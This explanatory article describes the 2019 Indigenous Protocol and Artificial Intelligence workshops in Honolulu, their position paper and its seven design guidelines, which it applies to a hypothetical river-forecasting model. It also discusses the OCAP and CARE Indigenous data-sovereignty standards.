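# Indigenous-led workshops producing protocols for designing AI systems

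## What are Indigenous-led AI workshops, and why did they begin?

Indigenous-led AI workshops are meetings at which Indigenous technologists, artists, scholars and knowledge keepers (people whose communities recognise them as trained to hold and pass on customary knowledge) work out how to design AI systems and live alongside them. Participants start from their own communities' customs rather than company rules or government principles. The best-known examples are two meetings in Honolulu in 2019, for which thirty-five people accepted invitations. Their central question was "From an Indigenous perspective, what should our relationship with AI be?" The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), from the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, collects their answers in design guidelines, essays, poems, artworks and notes on a software prototype.

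### Setting values for an AI system

Every AI system reflects somebody's choices about what matters. This is easiest to see in robotics. Designers give an autonomous robot an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes, and the robot picks the actions it calculates will raise its score. Suppose a farm robot scores a point for each kilo of fruit it picks and nothing else. Unless somebody adds the soil, the birds and the neighbours' water to the formula, they have no weight in the robot's decisions, and it can harm them without anyone intending it.

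A chatbot has no one-line formula of this kind, but its developers make the same sort of choice when they select training data, reward some answers over others and write down what the system must refuse. A value-setting process is any organised way of making such choices. A company's staff might draft the rules among themselves, an engineering association might consult its members, or a government might hold hearings. The Honolulu workshops were also a value-setting process. Participants began with the relationship between people and AI systems, including whether an AI system might be among the beings to whom people have obligations. In most other such processes, participants assume that the machine is a tool and ask whose interests it should serve.

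### What the organisers mean by "Indigenous"

The working group uses "Indigenous" as "connective tissue rather than descriptive skin", meaning that the word connects communities without claiming they are alike. Participants came from Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian), Māori, Lakota, Cree, Cherokee, Samoan, Euskaldunak (Basque) and several Aboriginal Australian communities, among others. The group insists that there is no single Indigenous perspective, because ways of knowing grow out of particular territories, and that scholars who lumped them together in the past did damage. None of the contributors claimed to speak for a community. The group describes the collection as a starting place that cannot substitute for a relationship with a specific community, so a developer who reads it has not consulted anybody by doing so.

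This modesty is slightly at odds with the rest of the argument, since a criticism of "Western" AI ethics needs something to contrast with it. The group resolves this by claiming only that "many" Indigenous knowledge systems do not place humans at the centre or the top. The similarities among these systems are enough to support that claim, but they would not support a universal Indigenous code for AI, and the group did not write one.

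### Three senses of "protocol"

The word in the workshops' title already had a life in three fields, and the organisers wanted all of them.

In Indigenous settings, protocol means guidelines for starting, keeping and changing relationships, whether with people or with animals, rocks and wind. It covers both formal ceremony and how a grandchild and a grandparent behave towards each other. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) explains, for example, that Hawaiians refrain from arguing at meals when poi, a staple food, is present. They do so because poi is pounded from the kalo (taro) plant, which in the traditional account grew from the buried body of Hāloa, the elder brother of the Hawaiian people's ancestor. The custom keeps people on proper terms with both their relatives and their food.

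Engineers also use the word "protocol" for the standards that let machines communicate. A browser can fetch a page from a server on another continent because both follow the same format for requests and responses. The working group was interested in how these standards prescribe as well as describe. Whoever writes one decides what counts as data, which operations are worth supporting, and what a successful exchange looks like, and everyone who connects afterwards inherits those decisions.

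For a biologist, a protocol is the written sequence of steps for an experiment, down to the concentration of each chemical. Here the group had a precedent from 2007, when Cheung and three co-authors wrote about handling human brain tissue in neurological research according to tikanga, the Māori body of knowledge and customary practice.

In the brain-tissue case, a technical procedure incorporated customary conduct and still produced usable science, which shows that the overlap between the two senses of "protocol" is more than verbal. Perhaps the standards and code of an AI system can incorporate such conduct too. The group wanted designers to recognise the cultural assumptions they already encode, and then to shape those assumptions deliberately. On this view, developers are building a relationship as well as a product, and they have to attend to that relationship.

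The analogy has a weakness, though, because a network standard works by being the same everywhere, while a community's protocol belongs to that community and its territory. A laboratory in New Zealand can ask Māori communities what tikanga requires of it, but the developers of a model used in a hundred countries have no such obvious community to consult. The group doesn't claim to have solved this problem, and it lists how to translate cultural values into computational concepts among its open questions.

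### The complaint about AI ethics declarations

The workshops began partly out of dissatisfaction with the many declarations on AI ethics that governments, universities and professional bodies issued in 2017 and 2018. The working group names the Montréal Declaration, the Toronto Declaration, a European declaration of cooperation on AI, and the design guidelines of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). It argues that most critical approaches to AI put human flourishing above everything else, and that because none of these efforts questioned placing humans at the centre, none offered anything really new on how to treat a new kind of entity. The group also objects that the declarations treat culture as one set of values among many, to be considered after the supposedly universal ones. Others had often used universal ethics to push aside what Indigenous communities valued.

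Lewis and colleagues had already made the point about human-centredness in July 2018, in reply to a manifesto by the technologist Joi Ito. They singled out Ito's approving mention of the IEEE's work on guidelines "around human well-being". One of the four, the Cree artist Archer Pechawis, feared not a rogue superintelligence but powerful systems that would work for governments and corporations and act on the same values that had fostered genocide against Indigenous peoples and brought the environment close to collapse. Two years later Jason Edward Lewis, the Concordia University professor who co-organised the workshops, repeated the point about human-centredness, telling Davidson (2020) that many of the new guidelines "mostly centre around the human". Davidson was writing for CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that supported the workshops.

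The group also wanted to get involved in AI early, before its foundations were set, because other people had used new technologies against Indigenous communities many times.

### Was the complaint fair?

The charge of human-centredness holds for the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which both the 2018 essay and the position paper cite. The IEEE Global Initiative's *Executive Summary* of the second version, from December 2017, says AI systems should "remain human-centric" and takes the increase of human well-being as its "metric for progress". It adds that "machines should serve humans and not the other way around". These statements give rivers and animals no independent claim.

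The charge is harder to sustain on culture. The same summary lists Shinto, Confucian and Ubuntu ethics alongside Aristotle and Kant, and describes engineers' first step in embedding norms as identifying those of the specific community where the system will operate. The IEEE Global Initiative's chapter *Classical Ethics in A/IS* (autonomous and intelligent systems) has a section on "the monopoly on ethics by Western ethical traditions". Its committee starts from nearly the same premise as the Honolulu group, that designers impose their own deepest values on what they build. The committee discusses Buddhist ethics, which rests on a metaphysics of relation, and Ubuntu, the southern African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. It presents Shinto as an indigenous, animist tradition in which rivers, rocks, cars and robots each have a spirit. That is about as far from human-centred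 as AI ethics got in 2017, and the position paper's unqualified "none of these efforts" ignores it.

It is less clear how much the chapter changed. Its committee recommends that people working on AI ethics explore Shinto, "though not necessarily as directly applicable", and offers Buddhist ethics as an additional method to use along with Western ones. It also classes Buddhist ethics with customary morals, as opposed to "scientifically led ethical discourse", and says liberal democratic values have room for everyone else's. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute commented that other traditions, including Indigenous ones, would face an unequal struggle to have liberal values "accommodate" them, which is close to the working group's own objection. Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology whose work the committee quotes, told The World (2018) that AI ethics mostly appealed to Western values such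 as freedom and autonomy. Wong was one of the researchers trying to widen the IEEE's scope, so the critics in Honolulu had more allies inside the institution than they acknowledged.

The text they criticized was also only a draft. The IEEE Global Initiative released this second version in 2017 as a request for comments. In the first full edition, published in 2019, it set the goal as "human flourishing and environmental sustainability". The position paper, dated January 2020, still cites the 2017 draft.

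The Montréal Declaration is better on the environment. Its first principle is that AI must permit the growth of the well-being of "all sentient beings", which includes at least animals. Another is that developers should limit harm to ecosystems and biodiversity at every stage of the hardware's life, including resource extraction. Public consultation had a visible effect here. The organisers started with seven values, none of them environmental, and finished with ten principles, including sustainability. But the preamble grounds the whole text in human beings' striving to fulfil their potential. The declaration also protects stones and rivers, which several Honolulu participants count as relations, only as parts of an ecosystem.

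Diversity is one of its ten principles, and the preamble asks readers to take cultural context into account when they interpret the principles, after somebody has already chosen them. The working group disliked that ordering. But the document also calls for developers to consider cultural diversity "from the moment algorithms are conceived". The working group is right about which values come first in these documents, though it overstates how little else is in them.

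### A robotics class in Sydney

The working group also traces its origins to a second, practical source, a one-day robotics workshop in November 2014 for twenty Indigenous children, aged eight to twelve, from a primary school in inner Sydney. *FCJ-209 Indigenous Knowledge Systems and Pattern Thinking* (Abdilla and Fitch, 2017) describes the workshop. Angie Abdilla is a Palawa (Aboriginal Tasmanian) designer who founded the consultancy Old Ways, New and later co-organised the first Honolulu workshop. Robert Fitch is a non-Indigenous roboticist, then at the University of Sydney. Abdilla developed the course in consultation with Allen Madden, an Elder of the Gadigal, on whose country the class met.

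The children worked in teams of two or three, each with a mentor. They built small wheeled robots from Lego kits and programmed them by joining blocks on a screen and typing in speeds and turns. In a courtyard, they chalked a map of Aboriginal Sydney for the robots to cross, with the Gadigal of the Eora Nation in the middle, Dharug country to the west, Dharawal to the southwest and Guringai to the north. Travellers between these nations follow protocols to acknowledge a boundary, and the teachers linked those protocols to the protocols of code. The exercise brought together two of the three senses of "protocol" more than four years before the Honolulu workshops.

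Nearly every team ended up with a working robot, and the children asked to come back. The evidence for success is feedback from mentors, teachers and the academic adviser. It shows that the format held the children's attention, but there was no test of what they had learned and no comparison group.

The article's larger aim is theoretical. Abdilla uses "pattern thinking" and "pattern recognition" as Indigenous terms. Pattern thinking, which Abdilla likens to the brain, is a system for understanding how everything connects. Pattern recognition, which Abdilla likens to the heart, is the lived sense of being one part of country among others, with no part ranking above the rest. Readers could confuse these ideas with the statistical technique by which a computer learns to tell a cat from a dog, as the working group describes the article as a study of how Aboriginal practices might inform "pattern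 recognition algorithms in robotics".

Abdilla and Fitch draw parallels between robotics and Aboriginal knowledge. A robot can never determine exactly where it is or what it is sensing, so it combines new observations with models built from earlier ones. Robots can share these models, and when bandwidth is short, they send each other only what is relevant. Fitch compares this with the custodianship of Aboriginal knowledge, which its keepers pass on through strict, compressed oral lore so that it stays true and useful. Fitch also points to "systems of systems", an engineering approach that considers machines together with the social and environmental processes around them.

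The article offers suggestive analogies, but no algorithm or test on a robot. It also doesn't explain how an objective function, which ranks outcomes, could incorporate pattern recognition in Abdilla's sense, which involves not ranking the parts of the world. Anyone who wanted to combine them would have to specify the formula. Some of the supporting science is also poor. Abdilla cites a popular book for the idea that belief systems partly construct DNA, which biologists reject, though the robotics parallels don't depend on this idea.

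### From the robotics paper to a research program

- 2017: Abdilla and Fitch publish their account of the Sydney class. Abdilla's own line of workshops continues in Australia, with later meetings in 2021 and 2024, according to ANAT, an Australian arts organisation that supported them.
- July 2018: Lewis, Noelani Arista, Pechawis and Suzanne Kite publish "Making Kin with the Machines".
- March and May–June 2019: the two workshops meet on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu.
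- January 2020: the position paper appears.
- From 2023: Abundant Intelligences, a six-year research program in Canada, New Zealand and the United States, takes up the work. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group describes it as a direct outgrowth of the workshops.

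## How were the two Honolulu workshops of 2019 run?

The workshops began with Jason Edward Lewis and Noelani Arista, a historian at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, who had already collaborated on videogame workshops in Honolulu. Arista had also forwarded Lewis the call for essays that led to "Making Kin with the Machines". When CIFAR invited proposals from around the world for workshops on AI and society, Arista suggested bringing in Angie Abdilla and ʻŌiwi Parker Jones, a Hawaiian researcher at Oxford who works on both brains and machine learning. Lewis, Abdilla and Parker Jones spent a year designing the first workshop. Two doctoral students, Suzanne Kite and Michelle Lee Brown, coordinated it, Kite internationally and Brown in Hawaiʻi.

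The organisers also had to agree on a name. In *Indigenous AI 101 with Jason Edward Lewis*, a Radical AI podcast interview, Lewis recalled that "Indigenous epistemology" or "Indigenous cosmology" could have been the title. The organisers liked "protocol" for its technical associations and its emphasis on doing things the right way. Lewis also wanted to get away from treating Indigenous knowledge as a thing of the past, and described protocols as "rules for living now".

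### Choosing the participants

The organisers looked for people with a professional interest in where Indigenous culture meets advanced digital technology, and considered their professional and community practice, gender, geography and career stage. They wanted an Indigenous majority with several non-Indigenous collaborators because, according to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, Indigenous voices tend to get lost in policy discussions that are supposed to be global, and outsiders often pick out the parts of Indigenous knowledge that suit them and misuse them. The organisers hoped that an "internal" conversation would start from the concerns of particular communities and stay focused on them.

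Peter-Lucas Jones, general manager of a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, told fellow participant Marlee Silva in an interview during the workshop that non-Indigenous people often organise the Indigenous conferences that Indigenous people are invited to. Organisers from similar communities, he said, already understand what colonisation did. Arista told University of Hawaiʻi News (2020) that being in a group whose members did "not have to explain or educate all the time" was memorable.

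The organisers deliberately brought together neuroscientists, engineers, poets, hula teachers, language keepers and policy staff, because they think Indigenous communities tend not to divide knowledge into separate disciplines. They made sure many artists took part, partly because art is a main way of passing on knowledge in many of these communities and partly because the group had to imagine the future and needed people who are good at that. They also insisted on bringing together elders and people early in their careers.

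Sources differ on how many people attended. The organisers expected about 20, according to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's announcement before the event, *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops*. One of the hosts gave the same figure, in much the same words, in the Hawaii Data Science Institute's *Indigenous Protocols and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a notice from three days after the workshop ended. Abdilla's consultancy, Old Ways, New, counts 40 "Indigenous technologists", but that number is too high, and some participants were not Indigenous or not technologists. The participant list for the first workshop has 34 names, close to the 35 acceptances the working group reports.

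Participants also came from the Coquille, Crow and Cheyenne communities. Davidson also lists Anishinaabe and Mohawk. The working group left these off its own list, even though an Anishinaabe artist took part in both workshops. Nobody represented a community in Africa, Asia or Latin America, though the organisers had a reading list on knowledge and technology in those regions. They acknowledge that "many, many voices were not present".

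The organizers found at least some participants through their own contacts. Megan Kelleher, a Barada and Gabalbara doctoral student from Queensland, knew Abdilla through LinkedIn. Jones had met Parker Jones at Oxford in 2018. Jones, Keoni Mahelona and Caleb Moses all worked on the same Māori speech-recognition project.

This way of selecting people probably skewed the discussion, since those who build language software for a living are likely to see AI as something their communities can use. Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne computer scientist, wrote beforehand that "Machine Learning will be leveraged against us or by us", which leaves no third option. Some participants had doubts. Melanie Cheung, a Māori neuroscientist and self-described slight technophobe, asked whether the money going into AI research would do more good in Indigenous health or environmental protection. Mahelona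 thought the future of AI was "looking bad", and trusted only AI that came from Mahelona's own people and communities. Still, both worked in technology, and the criteria gave the organisers little reason to invite somebody whose community wanted nothing to do with AI.

That matters less if the aim is to generate ideas, as it was here, than if it is to decide what a community wants.

### The money and the place

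Most of the money came from the first round of grants in CIFAR's AI & Society program. The program is part of a $125-million Canadian government strategy for AI, and the working group also credits support from Facebook and the RBC Foundation. A Canadian research council, Abdilla's consultancy and Lewis's research partnership also contributed money, and several units of the University of Hawaiʻi provided rooms and resources.

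Some of the backing came from a large technology company, and several participants feared what such companies would do with their data. Two CIFAR staff members, Brent Barron and Rebecca Finlay, were among the 34 participants, and Barron had worked extensively with the organisers on the design. The published texts are still strongly critical of big technology companies, so the funding doesn't seem to have softened them.

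The organisers chose Hawaiʻi partly for convenience. Lewis, Arista and Parker Jones are all Kanaka Maoli, and their connections there let the organisers arrange the meetings at fairly short notice. The islands also lie roughly halfway between the participants from New Zealand and Australia and those from North America, which divided the travel more evenly.

The organisers also had cultural reasons for choosing Hawaiʻi. Hawaiian genealogical chants tie people to their islands and to the other beings who live there, and the organisers thought this a good background for thinking about relationships with machines. They add that the stereotype of Indigenous people as too "primitive" for modern technology has been less influential in Hawaiʻi, where people talk of their history as one of exploration and experiment. Hawaiʻi also has one of the world's largest concentrations of Indigenous programmers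 and engineers, some of whom use Hawaiian in their programming. The organisers don't discuss one drawback of the location, which is that it gave Hawaiian participants and ideas more influence than those of, say, the Coquille could have.

### The first workshop

Participants could write a short, informal text about AI before they arrived. The working group reports two versions of the prompt, "What is your interest in AI?" and "What does the future look like for AI?", and most who replied answered the second. The organisers used the texts to introduce people to each other and start the discussion.

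The workshop opened on 1 March 2019 at Ka Waiwai, a Hawaiian cultural centre in Honolulu. Ty Kāwika Tengan, an anthropologist at the university, led a ceremony with two assistants in which the hosts welcomed the visitors with ʻawa, or kava, a drink made from the root of a Pacific plant. The ceremony was meant to ground the conversation in the territory where it took place and remind everyone of their obligations to their communities. On the second morning, Kekuhi Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani, a Hawaiian educator and chanter, taught the group the chant E Hō Mai and led them in it to clear their minds for working together. The organisers thought protocol should govern how people build AI, so they followed it in the workshop too.

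After introductions, the group turned to the protection of cultural knowledge. Many participants worried that outsiders would appropriate or misuse whatever they shared. The organisers scheduled three sessions on this, two on the first day and one on the second, for a total of two hours, twice the time they set aside for imagining the future. Participants agreed on two rules:

- The audio recordings were for internal use only.
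- Everyone would review the position paper before publication, so that knowledge which needed to stay among the participants did so.

Under these rules, people could speak about sensitive matters without first deciding what to make public. Outsiders therefore have no transcript. They can read what the organisers wrote down and what the participants later published, but they can't tell who argued for what.

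In the afternoon, participants split into five groups for an exercise that Brown had devised. They had to imagine a gathering of their own community 50 to 100 years ahead, at which people used an object or entity for their relations with specific AI systems. They had to work out what it would be, what it would be made of, how the community would engage with it, and how it would connect to their pasts and presents. Participants thus began with people they could picture and worked back to a machine that would fit among them, whereas designers often begin with what a new technology can do and then look for users.

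The organisers don't report what each group came up with, but Lewis's essay about the workshop describes some of the conversations over the two days. Māori participants were concerned about how knowledge would reach their grandchildren, and speculated with the others about "holographic aunties" who would help preserve it and pass it on. Hawaiians described the many steps of permission and thanks that go into making a fishing net, and suggested treating the making of hardware and software the same way. Sergio Garzon and Kūpono Duncan, two Honolulu artists, drew what they heard as people talked, and their pictures became reference points for the discussion.

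Brown asked what a community's AI would be like, which also assumed that the community would have AI. A group that thought its descendants should live without it would have had to refuse the exercise to say so. Kelleher raised this doubt in an interview, asking "do we have a choice to participate in it?" None of the workshop's five themes covers this question.

### From two dozen notes to five themes

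At the end of the first day the organisers had a list of 24 "areas of interest", which they published without tidying. Some of the notes are about art or databases. Others are about how to behave towards a machine, and these express different attitudes. One equates thanking a system with thanking a relative. Another is a warning that elders may end up talking only to non-human surrogates.

The group then sorted the material into seven clusters: the meaning of ethics in AI, the link between protocols and purpose, the ontologies (the categories of things and relationships) used to build systems, access and power, governance, prototypes, and a list of roles under the heading "AI as…". The next morning, at a university visualisation laboratory, they formed seven groups, discussed the clusters, and reduced them to five themes. In the afternoon they talked these through and planned further work.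 The position paper has the final versions:

- **Hardware and Software Sovereignty.** Communities should control the AI systems they use, so that they can trust those systems to help them meet their responsibilities.
- **How to Build Anything Ethically.** Indigenous people should design and build systems that reflect their ideas of kinship with non-human beings.
- **Language, Landscape, and Culture.** Developers should build respect for particular territories, and for the languages and cultures that grow from them, into the foundations of AI.
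- **Art Practice as Value Practice.** Art is a way of making and sharing knowledge, and can show developers what Indigenous values would look like in practice.
- **AI as Skabe (Helper).** People and AI systems should care for and support each other, with neither of them a slave or a tyrant.

The last theme began in the list of interests as the Anishinaabe idea of the *askabewis*, or *skabe*, "an unobtrusive but community-respected helper at ceremony". According to Lewis, the Anishinaabe participants offered this role as a model for how AI might support people, and talked about what people would owe in return.

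The seven clusters no longer included the Anishinaabe word or the ceremony. The helper remained only in an item under "AI as…" that read "AI as a helper: revitalization and preservation", next to items on medicine and archiving. It was now little more than a tool for saving languages and traditions. On the second day, the word and the obligation to the helper both returned in a theme subtitled "Reciprocity and Gratitude". The note about giving thanks may have helped bring back the obligation.

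The Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan wrote about the idea nine days after the workshop in a short text titled "Oshkaabewis or a Skynet". Skynet is the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The working group draws a similar contrast in the published theme, defining the skabe as a middle ground between *Blade Runner*, where AI is a slave, and *Terminator*, where it is a tyrant.

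A specific role in one people's ceremonies became a general heading for everyone, and the group explained it by reference to Hollywood. The role gained a moral point that an engineer in California can grasp at once. But the published definition no longer mentions ceremony, or that the helper is unobtrusive and has the community's respect. Designers could have drawn specific guidance from those details, for example that a system should stay in the background and that a community should have some say in whether the system deserves to be used.

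The sorting also left governance out of the titles of the five themes. The governance cluster had included data sovereignty, the responsibilities people might have to AI, and whether to have binding legal rules or a softer ethical framework. Both governance and data sovereignty returned in the seven design guidelines that the group later published. The notes on governance also include the consensus procedure of the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of nations that includes the Mohawk. Participants evidently thought of it as a possible model for AI, but the organisers don't say whether anybody proposed using it to make the workshop's own decisions.

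Participants felt rushed. Kelleher told Silva that two days had "just not been long enough". Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani, also speaking during the workshop, was unsure whether the group had got anywhere yet, and thought the big progress was the new network they were creating. Silva was a participant and the organisers published the interviews, so the interviews could be expected to lean towards praise, which makes these doubts more credible. Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani's verdict is probably fair for a two-day meeting of people who mostly hadn't met before.

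### The residency

The second workshop was a writing and art residency in two private houses in Kāhala, a district of Honolulu. The working group dates it from 26 May to 2 June, though the printed schedule ends on 1 June. Lewis, Arista, Kite and Brown organised it. Thirteen people attended, all of whom had been at the first workshop. Abdilla and Parker Jones, who had designed the first workshop with Lewis, did not attend.

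The timetable was loose. On most working days people wrote or built from nine until four, reported to each other for an hour, and then had dinner. There was one group outing, and a barbecue on the last day. The thirteen split into three groups:

- The Prototype group built a language app, which shows the user Hawaiian words for objects in front of the camera.
- The Vignette group made individual creative works, each a picture of a possible future with AI.
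- The Context group wrote background texts and organised the position paper as a whole.

Arista thought the social side was essential, and told University of Hawaiʻi News that working, eating and going to the beach together "became the basis for good relations and the foundation of our work". This followed the working group's definition of protocol, since people established a relationship first and then produced something together. It is hard to do this with a large group. The group of 34 had shrunk by more than half by the time most of the writing began, and those who could not spare a week in Honolulu had less influence on the result. But Ashley Cordes, a Coquille media scholar who attended only the first workshop, still has an essay in the collection.

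### A collection instead of a declaration

By the end of the residency, participants had rough drafts of most of the position paper. They had reviewed each other's work in the daily sessions, and everyone was to check the text for knowledge that should stay private. Lewis edited the collection, with Mikhel Proulx as managing editor. Kite and Brown were assistant editors, and Arista, Cheung and the Māori linguist Hēmi Whaanga advised. The finished version is dated 30 January 2020, eight months after the residency.

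In the announcement, the organisers promised a white paper on the outcome of the conversations. They published a collection of fourteen contributions, most of them signed. They chose this form because the conversation was at an early stage and they wanted readers to stay aware of the range of views. A joint declaration would also have contradicted their criticism of scholars who blend distinct Indigenous traditions into one.

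Because they were producing an edited collection, they also did not have to settle every disagreement. Mahelona quoted Jones as calling AI a puppet that people control with their data and knowledge. Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani took a very different attitude, suggesting that people name an AI system's minerals and electricity and give it a creation story, so that they could claim an almost family relationship with it.

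The seven guidelines are unsigned and belong to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group as a whole. In them, the group states that AI systems are part of the circle of relationships but leaves each community to decide what place the systems have in it. This is closer to Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani's view than to the puppet. In describing the workshops, the group mentions no vote and doesn't explain how it drafted the guidelines or handled objections. University of Hawaiʻi News reported that the guidelines cover the issues that participants "agreed were most important". The group claims less, calling them the closest thing to a summary of the participants' viewpoints and saying that they reflect "many of the concerns".

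The group could have published a note of who disagreed with which guideline without releasing any recordings. As it is, a developer who reads the guidelines can't tell which ones everyone accepted and which only some participants wanted. A note would have been more useful than a vote, which would not have added much. The organisers had invited the participants, who had no mandate from their nations, so a majority would not have represented any wider group.

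The authors decline to speak for their communities or for Indigenous peoples in general, and write that their aim is "not to represent but to encourage discussion". They consider themselves accountable first to each other and to their own communities. They labelled the guidelines "v.1" because they expect others to challenge the text and change it.

During the first workshop, Jones said that participants would next take the ideas home as a report and seek their communities' endorsement, because it was "not about us making the decision on behalf of our people". Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nahuewai, a student who had assisted at the ʻawa ceremony, was to translate the position paper into Hawaiian by the autumn of 2020.

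## What do the seven design guidelines require?

The "Guidelines for Indigenous-centred AI Design v.1" fill three pages of the position paper. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group wrote them for anyone who wants to build AI responsibly with Indigenous communities, including companies, governments and the people who draft regulations. The group designed them mainly for Indigenous settings but expects them to be useful elsewhere. Their stated goal is to help communities pass on knowledge, ceremony and practice from one generation to the next, and to frame their relationships with land, sea and sky.

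Each guideline is only a few sentences long and has no worked example, so an invented one may help. Suppose a regional water agency wants a model that forecasts a river's height, its temperature and where people can safely cross. The agency has twenty years of satellite images, and would also like to use the place names and stories of an Indigenous community on the river, because some of them record floods from long before there were satellites. In *AI*, an essay in the same collection, Whaanga lists stories and place names among the ways Indigenous peoples pass on knowledge orally.

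### The river forecast under the first six guidelines

The first guideline is **locality**. Designers should work in partnership with a specific community, so that the system can respond to that community and help care for it while still connecting to the wider world. The agency would therefore have to approach the community before deciding what to forecast. People on the river might want to know whether fish can get over a certain shoal, while engineers might assume that everyone wants the flow in cubic metres per second. Building a national model first and then asking the community to comment on it would breach the guideline. The group doesn't explain which community would be the partner if three live along the river, or what happens if they disagree.

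**Relationality and reciprocity** is harder to put into code. The system should understand how humans and non-humans depend on each other, and encoding these relationships is "a primary design goal". An engineer can encode the temperature at which fish eggs die, but it is much less clear how to encode what people owe the fish. Suppose a dam operator uses the forecasts to decide when to release water. A model trained only to reduce flood damage to houses could recommend a release that washes away the eggs, which would breach the guideline however accurate the forecasts were. Adding the fish later as a constraint probably wouldn't be enough, because a primary goal has to shape what the agency measures in the first place.

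Under **responsibility, relevance and accountability**, systems developed by, with or for Indigenous communities should be accountable to those communities "first and foremost". A public agency, which normally answers to a minister and a funder, would have to tell the community about errors before anyone else and give it the power to have a bad forecast investigated or the model switched off. Sending an annual accuracy report only to the ministry would breach the guideline. However, a national flood model that happens to cover this river is not obviously developed by, with or for the community, so its developers could argue that the guideline doesn't apply to them.

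The fourth guideline is to **develop governance from Indigenous protocols**. Suppose people on the river tell certain stories only in winter, and one family looks after the names of burial places. The software would have to follow those rules, for instance by withholding the stories outside winter and sending any request for the names to that family. The community would also decide, in its own way, who can approve an update. The agency would breach this guideline if it ran the model under its standard terms of service, with an Indigenous advisory committee it could ignore. The group accepts that existing protocols won't cover everything, so it wants people to adapt them and write new ones, some of which could also work for non-Indigenous communities.

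Under the fifth guideline, **recognising the cultural nature of all computational technology**, designers should know their own assumptions, be wary of the biases that come with them, and find ways to accommodate other people's. In the river model, an assumption could be as small as a database field. If the agency stores each place name as one point on a map, the record omits that the name covers a whole bend of the river, or that two families use different names for it. A typical breach would be to call the satellite data objective and the stories anecdotal without checking either against actual floods. An auditor can't inspect a designer's self-awareness, but could ask for a written list of assumptions and find out whether community members had a chance to correct it.

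Sixth, designers should **apply ethics to the "extended stack"**, all the hardware and software from the extraction of minerals and energy to the return of the materials to the earth. Suzanne Kite's essay in the collection turns this into a procedure for building hardware. The agency would have to find out where the metals in its processors came from, what powers the data centre, and what happens to river sensors that no longer work. If the power came from a dam that had ruined another community's fishing, running a model meant to protect the river would contribute to that harm.

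Designers must consider every component in their ethical evaluation, which is easy enough. But the "core ethic" is "do-no-harm", and no computer on sale could meet that literally, because mining always does some damage. A sensible reading, though the group did not write it down, is that the agency must look for the damage, reduce it, and drop the project if what remains is out of proportion to the benefit.

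### Data sovereignty, OCAP and CARE

The last guideline, **respecting and supporting data sovereignty**, is the most demanding. Communities "must control how their data is solicited, collected, analysed and operationalized" and decide when to share or protect it. The group explicitly applies this guideline to all AI systems, which closes the gap in the guideline on accountability.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to control how anyone collects, holds and uses data about them and their knowledge. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026), in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, trace the term to cloud computing, where "data sovereignty" means that data falls under the law of the country where it is stored. Under Indigenous data sovereignty, the laws and protocols of the Indigenous nation the data came from apply wherever a copy is held. A company could therefore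 obey every privacy law in the country where it keeps its servers and still breach that nation's laws or protocols.

Two standards, OCAP and the international CARE principles, set out the idea in detail. First Nations in Canada developed OCAP in 1998, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022) has been its steward since 2010. Participants in a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted CARE in November 2018, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*. They meant it to complement FAIR, the open-science principles that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The alliance objects that principles like FAIR make data sharing easier while ignoring history and differences in power.

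The definitions below follow *Understanding OCAP®* (First Nations Information Governance Centre) and *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020). The right-hand column applies them to the river.

| Principle | Meaning | On the river |
|---|---|---|
| OCAP: ownership | A community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information | The stories still belong to the community after the agency records them |
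| OCAP: control | First Nations have the right to seek control over every stage of research and information management | The community approves the plan, the training and any later use |
| OCAP: access | First Nations can reach information about themselves wherever it is, and decide who else may | The agency hands over the flood maps it made from the stories |
| OCAP: possession | Physical control of the data | The recordings sit on a server that the community runs |
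| CARE: collective benefit | Data should help Indigenous peoples develop, govern themselves and achieve fair outcomes | The community gets forecasts it can use |
| CARE: authority to control | Indigenous peoples set the rules for their data and take part in decisions about data that others hold | A community board decides who may query the place names |
| CARE: responsibility | People who work with the data build respectful relationships and the community's own skills | The agency trains local people to run the model |
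| CARE: ethics | Indigenous peoples themselves assess harms, benefits and future uses | The community judges whether a map of fishing places is too risky to make |

OCAP and CARE differ most over possession. Under OCAP, a people asserts and protects its ownership of data by physically controlling it, whereas CARE allows other organizations to hold it. An agency that kept a community's stories on its own server, with a community board approving each use, might satisfy CARE but not OCAP.

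Both standards cover more than names and stories. Carroll and colleagues count information about lands, skies and non-humans as Indigenous data, which would include the satellite images. The community can't stop satellites from taking these images, and the agency may be able to download them without asking anyone. Control becomes more practical when the agency combines the images with the place names, since the combination could show outsiders where the best fishing is. In *Ten simple guidelines for decolonising algorithmic systems*, a 2025 guide for people who work with Māori data, O'Neale, Wilson and colleagues warn that personal data can include plants, animals and landscape. They add that merging individual records into totals, a common way to protect privacy, may not protect a group's privacy.

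The First Peoples' Cultural Council (2026), which supports First Nations languages in British Columbia, gives an example of a breach. Large technology companies often release models under open licences, so anyone can reuse language data that the companies acquired without proper consent. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) notes that much of what past researchers took from communities is also now online, where bots collecting training data are likely to scrape it. If the water agency released its model openly, it could not take the stories back, because deleting a recording does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

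The working group has some reservations about the language of these standards. It wants a fundamental review of "ownership" and "property", which it regards as products of non-Indigenous law, and the O in OCAP stands for ownership. The First Nations Information Governance Centre (2020) partly answers this by saying that OCAP goes beyond the strict definition of each component and reflects First Nations' own view of jurisdiction and collective rights. Communities also have to deal with contracts and courts, where "ownership" is the term that has legal effect.

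### Passing knowledge on and keeping it back

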